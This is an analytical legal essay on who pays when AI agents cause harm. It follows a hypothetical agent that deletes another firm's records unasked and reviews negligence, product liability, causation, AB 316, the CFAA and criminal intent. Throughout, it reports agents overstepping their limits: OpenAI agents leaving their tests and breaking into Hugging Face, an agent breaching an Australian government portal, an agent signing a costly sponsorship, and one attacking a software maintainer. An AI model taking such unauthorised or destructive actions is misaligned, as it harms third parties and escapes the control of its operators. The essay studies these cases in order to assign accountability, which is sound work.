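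In a hypothetical case, a retailer tells an AI agent to cut its storage costs. A software vendor sells the agent, which runs on another company's model. The retailer's storage account also holds a logistics firm's shipping records, left there after a joint project. The agent notes in its log that the largest folder carries the logistics firm's name, deletes the folder and its backups, and reports a saving. The logistics firm spends $700,000 rebuilding the records and loses $300,000 in orders. The agent was an actor in this case because nobody asked for the deletion.

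### Finding the defendants

The obvious defendants are the retailer as user, the vendor as deployer, and the company that trained the model as developer. The logistics firm has no contract with the vendor or the developer, so the limits on liability in their terms of service don't bind it. It could also sue the employee who typed the instruction, but employers are normally liable for their employees' carelessness at work and have more money. It can't usefully sue the model, which is not a legal person and owns nothing.

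Sometimes there is no owner to sue. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes work by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard, who sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them, much as medieval English law sorted animals. They compare a city's help chatbot to a Pomeranian and a system that ranks emergency patients to a pit bull. They compare an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed to a fox, which the law mostly tolerates, and a dangerous system with no accountable owner to a wolf.

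Farrar gives the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face as one example of the wolf. But once OpenAI had traced those agents, they had a rich and identifiable owner, so they seem closer to pit bulls that got off the lead. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a software maintainer, is a better example of a wolf in practice, because its owner is still anonymous.

### Choosing a theory for each defendant

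*Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care that injures somebody to whom the defendant owed a duty. A negligence claim treats the model as a thing, because the fault lies in how people built, tested, set up or supervised it. US judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, a test that comes from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. In a yearly version, leaving out the precaution is negligent if

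$$B < (N_0 - N_1) \times L,$$

where $B$ is the yearly cost of the precaution, $N_0$ and $N_1$ are the expected numbers of accidents a year without it and with it, and $L$ is the average loss.

Suppose the vendor's agents do a million jobs a year and delete a stranger's data in ten of them, at an average loss of $20,000. The product can ask for confirmation before a permanent deletion, but the vendor ships it with that step turned off. Turning it on would cost $50,000 a year in customers' time and prevent nine of the ten accidents. The vendor's choice to leave it off saves $50,000 a year but exposes strangers to $180,000 of extra losses, which is good evidence of negligence.

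The retailer was careless in a different way, since it gave the agent administrator access to an account that held somebody else's records. The case against the developer depends on what it knew. Suppose its tests showed that the model deleted files outside its task in 2% of runs designed to provoke such deletions, and it didn't tell the vendor. The developer may reply that it owed no duty to a stranger. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators would write a duty of care for AI firms into federal law, which would partly settle that argument.

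Negligence also requires foreseeable harm. No one could have predicted that this agent would delete this folder. Some legal scholars would ask only whether people could foresee the general kind of failure. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that this test helps to establish a duty, but objects that it doesn't show how to divide fault among several parties who could all foresee roughly the same thing.

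*Product liability*, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, also treats the model as a thing. US courts recognise defects in manufacture, design and warnings, and a claimant who alleges a bad design usually has to describe a reasonable alternative. This is easy in a claim against the vendor, because the confirmation step already existed. If the claim is against a developer, the alternative might be a differently trained model. Someone harmed by Mythos 5 could point to the unreleased version that Anthropic rewarded for accepting failure, but they would have to show that it would have behaved better.

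US courts have long doubted whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide. A model state bill from the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) would remove the doubt by designating the largest developers as manufacturers, unless somebody else had substantially altered the AI model. Its factors for deciding whether a model is defective include testing before release and the adequacy of control mechanisms.

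The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product if a company places it on the market or puts it into service after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes the product was defective. The court may also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

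Our logistics firm could not claim under the directive, which allows only natural persons to claim and excludes data used for professional purposes. If the agent had deleted a family's photographs, the family could have claimed. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), the Italian member of the European Parliament Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the case for a new attempt. Until one succeeds, a European business in the firm's position has to rely mostly on national law.

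Courts in the United States usually refuse to award compensation for purely financial loss between parties who have no contract with each other, and courts have disagreed about whether lost data counts as damaged property. The logistics firm should therefore plead the deletion as damage to its property and the lost orders as a consequence of that damage.

*Vicarious liability* makes one party pay for a wrong committed by someone acting on its behalf, as when an employer pays for a crash its driver causes on a delivery. It treats the wrongdoer as an actor. If a human technician had read the folder's label and deleted the folder anyway, the retailer would have had to pay even if its managers had been perfectly careful.

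The logistics firm can't treat the AI agent as legally equivalent to the technician. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and cannot be agents in the legal sense. A Restatement isn't binding, but courts often follow it. This rule helps the retailer, which would have been automatically liable for the technician's carelessness. With the software, the logistics firm has to prove that the retailer itself was careless.

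Treating software as an instrument can also hurt a defendant, as it did in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after he travelled. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The British Columbia tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It found negligent misrepresentation, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages. The tribunal hears small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts.

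A company that supplies AI software can be its customers' legal agent, even if the software itself can't be. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and all of them rejected him. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California held in July 2024 that he could sue Workday as an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly delegated the work of rejecting applicants to it. She reasoned that the software took part in the decisions and did more than apply the employers' criteria by rote.

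*Mobley* treats the program as an instrument and the vendor as the actor, but the vendor's position depends on how much the program decides. The court ruled only on whether the claim could go ahead, and it relied on anti-discrimination statutes that extend an employer's duties to its agents. The logistics firm has no such statute to rely on, so *Mobley* would help it only by analogy.

| Theory | How it treats the model | What somebody must prove | Where it fits in the invented case |
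|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Thing | The defendant did not take reasonable care | Retailer, vendor and developer |
| Product liability | Thing | The product was defective | Vendor and developer |
| Vicarious liability | Doer | Someone acting for the defendant committed a wrong | Retailer, if courts departed from the Restatement |
| Superseding cause (a defence) | Usually doer | A later event makes it unfair to blame the defendant | Any defendant that blames the agent's decision |

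### Proving causation

The logistics firm has to show, for each defendant, that the loss would probably not have happened without that defendant's fault. To hold the vendor liable, it must show that a confirmation request would have stopped the deletion. The vendor may answer that the retailer's staff approved everything. If records show that they clicked "yes" to 95% of earlier requests within two seconds, the missing step probably made no difference, even if leaving it out was careless.

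Causation is harder to prove against the developer, because a better model might also have deleted the folder. Suppose the developer had a safer version that deleted files outside its task in 0.5% of test runs, compared with 2% for the released version. If the safer version would only have prevented deletions and never caused new ones, the chance that it would have prevented this one is

$$1 - \frac{r_{\text{safer}}}{r_{\text{released}}} = 1 - \frac{0.5}{2} = 75\%.$$

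That meets the usual civil standard of more likely than not. If the safer version had a rate of 1.5%, the chance that the developer's choice caused the harm would be only 25%. The developer would then owe nothing in this case or any like it, even though its choice had caused a quarter of the harms. Many US courts have used the same arithmetic in toxic chemical cases, asking whether exposure at least doubled the risk.

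Evidence from the incident would be better than an average. An expert could rerun the agent from the moment before the deletion with the confirmation step turned on, or with a notice on the folder. In Anthropic's reruns of Opus 4.7, by the same formula, the notice prohibiting access had a two-thirds chance of stopping a run that would otherwise have continued. The logistics firm would need the log, the original model and the full setup to do such reruns, and the defendants hold all three. If a company that controlled the logging kept poor records, Yao would let the court draw conclusions against it or require it to disprove the claim.

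A defendant whose fault contributed to the harm may still plead a *superseding cause*, a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. The classic example is an unforeseeable act by a third person. The vendor might argue that the agent read the label, understood it and decided to delete the folder anyway, and that this decision broke the causal link between the vendor's settings and the loss.

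The argument that an AI agent's own decision breaks the chain of causation is hard to sustain whether the agent is treated as a thing or as an actor. If it is only a thing, it made no independent decision that could break the chain. If it can make such a decision, it begins to look like an employee, and then somebody ought to pay for its wrongs. The argument is also weak because a later event doesn't normally excuse a defendant if the risk of that event was what made the conduct careless. For example, a confirmation step exists to stop an agent from deleting the wrong files, so such a deletion wouldn't normally excuse a defendant who carelessly left the step out.

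If an outsider hijacked the agent, the defendants would have a better case, because the outsider would have acted deliberately. But a deployer that gave an agent wide access and let it read strangers' messages could hardly call a hijacking unforeseeable. Under the EU directive, a third party's contribution does not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective product owes the victim.

### Meeting the defences

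Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, added by AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They may still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, raise other defences, and point to the fault of "any other person or entity".

AB 316 bars the vendor from pleading that its agent decided by itself to delete the folder. But the vendor's lawyer can still argue that no reasonable company would have expected an agent told to save money to delete another firm's records. That argument is close to the barred one, since what an agent does unasked is often also hard to predict. The lawyer can add that the retailer would have approved the deletion anyway, that the retailer gave the agent too much access, that the developer didn't share its test results, and that the logistics firm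 should have had its own copy.

The rewritten excuse is weaker than the original because the logistics firm can answer it with evidence. The developer's tests help show what it could foresee, and after the incidents of 2026 a large vendor can hardly claim it had never heard of agents overreaching. A small firm that followed the developer's instructions and encountered a new kind of failure might make the excuse truthfully, and it could still win.

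Superseding cause is the harder drafting problem. The section preserves "any *other* affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation", and superseding cause is a matter of causation. The word "other" suggests that a defendant who argues only that the agent acted independently is still raising the barred defence, but that a defendant can argue that an outsider hijacked the agent. That seems the most sensible reading, though the section isn't explicit.

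AB 316 also creates no new claim, so the logistics firm still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong. If the vendor had turned on the confirmation step, the retailer had limited the agent's access and the developer had tested the model thoroughly, the firm could lose even if no defendant blamed the AI's autonomy. AB 316 removes one defence but doesn't close the responsibility gap. SB 53, the Californian law on developers' safety frameworks and incident reports, doesn't close it either, because it doesn't cover private compensation. The criminal law also leaves the gap open, because it is mostly about intent.

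### Dividing the damages

Most US states divide damages by *comparative fault*, which means assigning each party a percentage of the fault. The model gets no percentage, even though it chose the harmful means, because a court can divide damages only among parties who could pay them, and AB 316 defines AI as a "system", not a person or entity. The model's decision still affects the percentages, because it leads the court to consider who could have prevented that sort of decision.

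A jury that believed the logistics firm's evidence might divide the $1 million like this:

| Party | What it did wrong | Share of fault | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor (deployer) | Turned off confirmation for permanent deletions | 40% | $400,000 |
| Retailer (user) | Gave administrator access to an account holding another firm's records | 25% | $250,000 |
| Developer | Did not pass on test results showing deletions outside the task | 25% | $250,000 |
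| Logistics firm (claimant) | Left its only copy in somebody else's account | 10% | $100,000, which it does not recover |

The percentages are judgments, and small changes in the facts could shift them a lot. If the vendor had left the confirmation step on and the retailer had turned it off after a clear warning, the retailer might bear 60% or more. If the developer had warned the vendor in writing, the developer's share might fall to almost nothing and the vendor's would rise. If the agent had not seen whose folder it was, the retailer would seem more at fault for having mixed the files, and the developer perhaps slightly less.

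How much the logistics firm collects also depends on which defendants can pay. If each defendant owes only its own share and the vendor is bankrupt, the firm gets $500,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the firm can collect the full $900,000 from any one defendant, which must then try to recover the others' shares. California applies that rule to economic losses such as these. With the vendor bankrupt, the retailer and the developer would probably each pay $450,000 in the end.

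Contracts can change who pays yet again. If the retailer had promised to cover the vendor's legal losses, it could have to pay $650,000 despite being only a quarter at fault. The vendor may have made similar promises to the developer. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute, on strict liability, would void contracts that force others to cover a leading developer's liability. That seems wise because the firm with the most bargaining power is not always the one best able to prevent the harm.

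### Whether fault should decide

The Trump administration has been relying on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI companies careful. Stanciuc reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress AI's creators should be "liable for what they build and generate". Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns in the same article that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that current law might hold nobody liable. If Weil is right, existing law cannot provide the deterrence Bessent wants.

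One argument for *strict liability*, which requires no proof of fault, is that it covers the accidents that careful companies still have. After the vendor turns on the confirmation step, its agents still delete a stranger's data about once a year, causing a $20,000 loss. Under negligence, the victims bear that loss. If the vendor grows tenfold, victims lose $200,000 a year and the vendor still pays nothing. Under strict liability, the vendor pays, so it has a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought to require, or to keep agents out of jobs where the losses exceed the benefits. Victims also don't need internal test results to show what went wrong in training.

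Current law offers little room for strict liability outside product claims. US courts impose it on abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, but usually only if the activity is uncommon and stays highly dangerous even when people take care. Using an office agent to tidy files meets neither condition. Extending strict liability to such agents would take legislation. The Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill would let victims recover "without proving negligence, defect, or absence of human control". Under such a rule, it would not matter whether the model was an instrument or an actor. But the bill covers only catastrophic harms from the most advanced models, so the logistics firm would probably still have to prove fault.

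The best argument for negligence is that it makes whoever could have avoided the harm pay for it. A developer that must pay for everything its model does will also pay when a retailer gives the model bad permissions or a criminal gives it orders. The developer might respond by withholding useful models, or by releasing them only to customers who can afford the insurance. Users who know that the developer will pay also have less reason to check what they are authorising. Negligence avoids much of this, but it is harder for the victim to prove. A small firm may spend more than its loss on experts who can say what a reasonable developer would have done, in an industry whose practices change every few months.

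Several proposals in Congress would make developers liable to third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which Wu describes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026), would make it easier for third parties to sue, and Stanciuc adds that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. A narrower bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy is closer to negligence, because it would make developers liable if they had failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking capabilities.

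The draft SAFE AI Act follows the line between instrument and actor most closely. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says it would hold developers liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties". On a plain reading, this covers both the deletion and the money-making agent's break-in to strangers' accounts, because no one intended either. It does not cover the ordered break-in, which the user intended. The clause would therefore make developers liable for harm from their models' own choices and leave misuse to other law.

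The choice of whom to hold liable depends largely on whose intention counts. If an outsider hijacks an agent to steal, only the outsider intends the theft, not the developer or the user. A developer would have a strong financial reason to argue that a vague instruction such as "cut costs, whatever it takes" covered what the agent did. Großmann's advice to establish intention independently of the outcome would be useful here.

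The bill is still a draft, and Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. According to the announcement of the outline (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors intend the bill as a minimum that states may exceed, so AB 316 would presumably remain in force.

The division in the SAFE AI Act seems about right. When a person orders a harm, that person should pay first, and the developer should pay only if it was careless about safeguards. When a model chooses the harm, the developer or deployer is better placed to reduce the risk and insure against it, because neither the victim nor an ordinary user could do much about the tendency that training gave the model. The main drawback is that every large claim would include a dispute over whether the person or the model chose the harm, often with poor evidence.

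### A risky agent without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale argue that AI programs act on behalf of people and create risks, but have no intentions in the human sense. If liability depends on intention, a company could escape it by giving a job to software. They would therefore hold AI to objective standards, such as reasonable care, or presume that it intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people and organisations that design, deploy and use it would bear the responsibility.

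The invented claim shows why this is attractive. An employee who deletes a neighbour's files may be liable for interfering with property even if he thought they were his employer's, because he meant to delete them. No person meant to delete the logistics firm's folder. Ayres and Balkin would let a court treat the deletion as if someone had meant it, or ask whether a reasonable technician would have checked who owned the files, as one obviously would have. The retailer would then lose the advantage it now gets from using software instead of an employee.

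This approach sensibly treats the agent as an actor when the court judges the conduct and as an instrument when the court decides who should pay. But three parties could have to pay, and calling all of them responsible doesn't settle how to divide $1 million among them. The comparison with a reasonable human is also hard to apply to a model that can read 10,000 files in a minute but misunderstand a label that a trainee would get right.

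Others will object to the words "without intentions". Mythos 5 worked persistently to publish its malicious package, and it would be odd to ignore that because the model may have no inner life. Ayres and Balkin can mostly accept this, since their standard works whether or not the model has intentions. But a court applying that standard may stop looking at what the agent was aiming at, even though that evidence would help show which human precaution failed. An agent that misread the label calls for different precautions from one that read it correctly and went ahead.

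### The reasonable agent

Yao proposes that courts classify the particular step that caused harm, rather than the incident as a whole, by using the log to answer four questions. Did a person set an overall goal? Does a chain of the agent's subgoals and actions connect that goal to the harmful step? Was the step within the agent's permissions? Did it cross a high-risk boundary, such as affecting a third party or doing something irreversible, without confirmation?

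If an agent takes an unauthorised step to achieve the user's goal, Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor. A client who specifies only the result is usually not liable for the contractor's methods. His example is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to find him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman had not approved a payment like that, so Yao would mainly hold liable whoever built or supplied an agent that could commit its user to it. Heyneman would share liability if he had knowingly given the agent authority to sign contracts.

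Yao compares an agent that instead substitutes a goal of its own to an employee on a "frolic", who has left his duties to pursue his own business. In that case, the user's liability ends and the developer becomes strictly liable for a defective design.

The deletion falls on the contractor side, because removing large files is a fairly direct way to cut storage costs. The retailer would owe little unless it had controlled or approved the deletion, although a jury might still blame it for the broad access. The vendor and the developer would face most of the claim, and the standard of care for them would be Yao's "reasonable agent". It has four requirements:

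- The agent asks for confirmation before any high-risk action.
- It shows how uncertain its advice is and where the advice came from.
- It checks periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
- The company that controls the logging keeps records that nobody can alter unnoticed.

The strength of this proposal is that a judge can check most of it without understanding how a neural network works, for example by finding out whether the vendor turned on confirmation for permanent deletions. The change is also modest, since coding tools already ask permission before they run certain commands. Yao wants them to ask as well before they spend a customer's money, publish claims about a named person or destroy a stranger's property.

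The legal comparisons are less convincing. A client escapes liability for a contractor partly because the victim can sue the contractor, but with an AI agent there is no contractor to sue. Yao puts the developer or deployer in the contractor's place, which is an indirect way of arriving at product liability. The frolic doctrine fits even worse, because it depends on an employee serving his own purposes. An AI agent that drifts from its task has no identifiable purpose of its own, and one that deletes files to save its user money is plainly acting for the user.

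Yao also often names "the developer, tool provider, or deployer" together. This hardly matters to the logistics firm if they are jointly liable, but it leaves open how the vendor and the developer should divide the $650,000 between them. The four requirements suggest a way to divide it. Confirmation and logging are mostly the deployer's job, because it builds the product, while the model's tendency to ignore a label comes from training. A court could assign most of the loss to the vendor if a confirmation step was missing, and to the developer if the step was there and the agent bypassed it.

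A company could satisfy the checklist and still sell a dangerous agent. Yao concedes that nobody has yet tested the standard against real verdicts, and that users may get used to confirmation requests and stop reading them. A confirmation step that appears 200 times a day offers no real protection. Courts would do better to ask how often the step stops a mistake, which deployers could measure by planting a few obviously wrong requests and counting how many their customers approve.

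## Finding criminal intent when no person meant the harm

In the hypothetical deletion, the vendor, the retailer and the developer could all owe money, although none of them wanted the logistics firm's records destroyed. A prosecutor would struggle to convict any of them, because most serious crimes require proof beyond reasonable doubt of both a guilty act and a guilty mind. A civil jury can divide the damages among several careless parties, but a prosecutor can't combine their carelessness into criminal intent.

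Whether the model was an instrument or an actor matters more in criminal law than in civil law. If the model was an instrument, the person who used it usually had the guilty mind, but if it was an actor, it committed the act itself and perhaps nobody had criminal intent.

Crimes differ in how culpable a state of mind they require. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many US states have drawn on, defines four grades. People act *purposely* if they aim at a result and *knowingly* if they are practically certain it will follow. They act *recklessly* if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and *negligently* if they should have noticed such a risk but didn't. Criminal negligence requires a gross departure from reasonable care, so the vendor's decision to save $50,000 on confirmation requests might well not qualify.

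### Routes to a human defendant

*Innocent agency* makes a person guilty of a crime committed through somebody who doesn't know what they are doing. If a man gives a nurse poison labelled as medicine and she unknowingly kills a patient with it, only he is guilty of murder. US federal law similarly punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if they did it themselves. A person can also be convicted of war crimes through *perpetration through another person*, as *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes* explains.

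A user who orders a break-in is guilty by this route, or simply as someone who used a tool, even if the agent does nearly all the work, as Claude did in the 2025 espionage campaign. A human helper who realises that the job is a crime is no longer innocent, and the person who gave the order usually becomes an accomplice rather than the perpetrator. An agent that writes that its target is off limits looks a bit like that helper. But no court can convict the agent, so it makes sense to keep treating the user as the perpetrator.

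The doctrine of innocent agency can't be used to convict the user of the money-making agent, because the user didn't wilfully cause a break-in. As KQED put it, OpenAI's models "were told to hack" but "were not told to leave the building", so the company's staff didn't wilfully cause one and can't be convicted this way either.

*Aiding and abetting* means helping someone else commit a crime and intending the crime to succeed. When a user orders a break-in, the developer has helped in a sense, but a developer that bans attackers doesn't want them to succeed. In the money-making case, nobody aided a crime, because the user didn't commit one and the agent isn't capable of committing one.

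Florida is investigating OpenAI over a crime that a person committed. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* announces an inquiry that covers the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The state demanded organisation charts and lists of the staff working on ChatGPT on particular dates, which would help it find out who at the company knew what.

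Recklessness and criminal negligence seem a better fit for a developer that released or supervised an agent badly. But a prosecutor needs an offence that allows one of these lower grades of fault. Manslaughter does, so a developer whose agent killed someone might be charged, while one whose agent copied a million private files might not.

One precedent is the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking away from the road, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. A county attorney had found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez's job was to watch the car as it drove, but often nobody is assigned to watch an AI agent that runs overnight.

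*AI Systems and Criminal Liability* (2024) identifies two obstacles to a negligence charge: AI is hard to predict, and its developers have no settled standard of care. It considers new endangerment offences, which punish people for creating a danger, but favours regulation. An offence of running a hacking test without adequate containment would avoid the problem of intent, because a court would judge what the staff did before the agents acted. But lawmakers would have to draft it narrowly, or companies might test less.

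*Corporate liability* in US federal law makes a company guilty of a crime that an employee commits at work at least partly for the company's benefit. An AI agent isn't an employee, so the prosecutor still has to find a guilty human. Some courts have let prosecutors combine what different employees knew. Between them, the OpenAI staff who handled the June alert and the July crash arguably knew that the agents kept getting out. But their combined knowledge doesn't amount to an intention to enter Hugging Face's servers.

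Under Australia's Criminal Code, a prosecutor can prove a company's guilty mind by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. An "employee, agent or officer" must still commit the physical act, and a court would have to decide whether the legal meaning of "agent" could include software.

| Route | What the prosecutor must prove | User who ordered a break-in | User who asked the agent to make money |
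|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent agency | The defendant wilfully caused the act | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Aiding and abetting | Somebody committed a crime and the defendant meant to help | Unnecessary, since the user is the perpetrator | Not guilty, because there was no crime to aid |
| Recklessness or criminal negligence | The defendant ignored or grossly failed to notice a serious risk, and the offence allows for that | Unnecessary | Possible if somebody died, unlikely for a break-in |
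| Corporate liability | An employee committed the crime at work, partly for the company | The user's employer is guilty too, if the order was for its benefit | The employer is not guilty without a guilty employee |

### Unauthorised access as a test case

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its broadest offence applies to whoever "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. Someone who tells an AI agent to get into a named firm's customer database intends the access, knows that the firm hasn't allowed it and receives the information. The prosecutor can prove every element without discussing the agent's state of mind.

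The user who asked only for money didn't intend to access anybody's account. The agent did, in the sense that it chose the accounts and worked to get into them, but the offence applies to "whoever" does the act. On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, read that word to mean a person. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the case, in which Amazon sued Perplexity over an AI assistant that shops on Amazon for its users. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted by the law firm Shumaker), attributed the access to the user, and lifted an order against Perplexity.

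This was a civil case at an early stage, and Shumaker notes that the court didn't announce a universal rule for attributing what an AI does. The court also relied on how the assistant worked. *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) excerpts the opinion, which found that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face came much closer to operating wholly independently. Even if their access counts as OpenAI's, it wasn't intentional, because nobody at the company knew where the agents were until a week after the break-in ended. According to a Reuters report on Stockopedia, one of the judges asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" A "yes" wouldn't have helped a prosecutor much, because the agent still wouldn't count as a "whoever" under the statute.

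Lawyers disagree about whether prosecutors can get around this. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) point to a CFAA offence that includes recklessness, and argue that a company risks liability if it disables safeguards and leaves a hacking model connected to outside networks. But that offence applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and then "recklessly causes damage", so the access must still be intentional even if the damage is only reckless.

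Their precedents have the same weakness. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers and did more damage than he had intended. But he had written it to get into other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche*, the carmaker sent the software update on purpose, and only the damage was unintended. OpenAI's staff had authorised attacks on test targets, so neither case fits very well.

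Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, is more sceptical. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". Under the Department's policy, prosecutors should be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised.

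The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports on the intrusion would read like an indictment with a confession if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". He is right, but the swap also supplies the missing mental element, because an employee has a mind that the law recognises.

Elimu Kajunju, another lawyer Johnson interviewed, thinks that only the first company could say it didn't know its agents might do this, and that after several incidents a repeat is "at a minimum knowing". This argument has some merit. Suppose one test run in 10,000 ends with an agent breaking into a stranger's network, and a company does 100,000 independent runs. It can expect about ten intrusions, and the chance of none is about 0.005%. The company is practically certain that some agent will break in somewhere.

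Courts don't usually treat this kind of statistical certainty as knowledge, though. A builder who is sure that somebody will die on a project employing thousands of people doesn't knowingly kill the worker who falls. In 1986 Congress changed the mental element of this offence from "knowingly" to "intentionally", so even proof of knowledge might not be enough. Kajunju's argument works better for recklessness, which the main access offence doesn't cover.

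The case would be much stronger against staff who learned that an AI agent was inside a stranger's system without permission and let it carry on. A prosecutor could argue that they had adopted the access as their own, although a failure to stop something is still harder to prosecute than an order to do it.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risk assessment behind each decision to reduce safeguards and the name of the person who approved it. They see such records as a defence to a charge of recklessness. That's true if the precautions were sensible, but a memo in which someone describes the danger and accepts it also proves that that person knew of the risk.

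### What authorities have done about the intrusions

Authorities have responded publicly to the Hugging Face intrusion with civil claims, demands for records and a congressional inquiry. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, according to the State attorneys general's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). The FBI declined to comment in July. In the letter, 15 states warned that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", as City & State PA's *Sunday calls for transparency from OpenAI after unprecedented Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports, and told the company to preserve its records.

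Alabama then issued a subpoena under its consumer-protection law (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A prosecutor alleging recklessness would have to prove that a particular person saw the risk and ignored it.

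California sued OpenAI on 16 November under state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, so it doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to break into Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Both allegations concern what people did before the agents got out. California wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any resulting profits (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

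An earlier intrusion in Australia more closely matches the harmless request. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into a government portal without permission, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, add that the portal held private Medicare data, though the agents didn't reach individual medical records. OpenAI took almost three months to tell the government.

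Nobody had asked for any hacking in that case, so intent is even harder to find than in the Hugging Face intrusion. Australian computer crimes can require as much proof of intent as the CFAA. For the offence of impairing stored data, AustLII's *Computer-Based Crime* lists both an intention to cause the impairment and knowledge that it is unauthorised. The government's review of the incident, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, recommends that ministers consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of such incidents and also calls for "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct".

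US federal enforcement mostly targets people who use AI as an instrument. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told the Attorney General to prioritise Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to get into a computer illegally, but it doesn't change what prosecutors have to prove.

### Hallevy's three models

In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), the Israeli law professor Gabriel Hallevy proposed three models of criminal liability, which can apply together.

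Under *perpetration via another*, the AI is an innocent agent, and the user or programmer who intended the crime is guilty. This covers the break-in that the AI was ordered to commit.

Under *natural probable consequence* liability, people answer for a crime they didn't plan if a reasonable person in their position would have foreseen it. Hallevy imagines an autopilot instructed to protect its mission. When the human pilot sees a storm and tries to turn back, the autopilot treats him as a threat and kills him. If the programmers were careless, they are guilty only of an offence that requires no more than negligence. But if they set the AI to commit one crime and it committed another, Hallevy would hold them responsible for the second as though they had intended it.

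This would make a user liable if they ordered a break-in at one firm and their agent wrecked a supplier's network on the way. It would rarely cover the money-making agent, because negligence isn't enough for unauthorised access. The harsher half of the model is also unpopular as a rule for human accomplices. The Model Penal Code leaves it out, and California largely abolished it for murder in 2018, because it convicts people of serious crimes they never intended.

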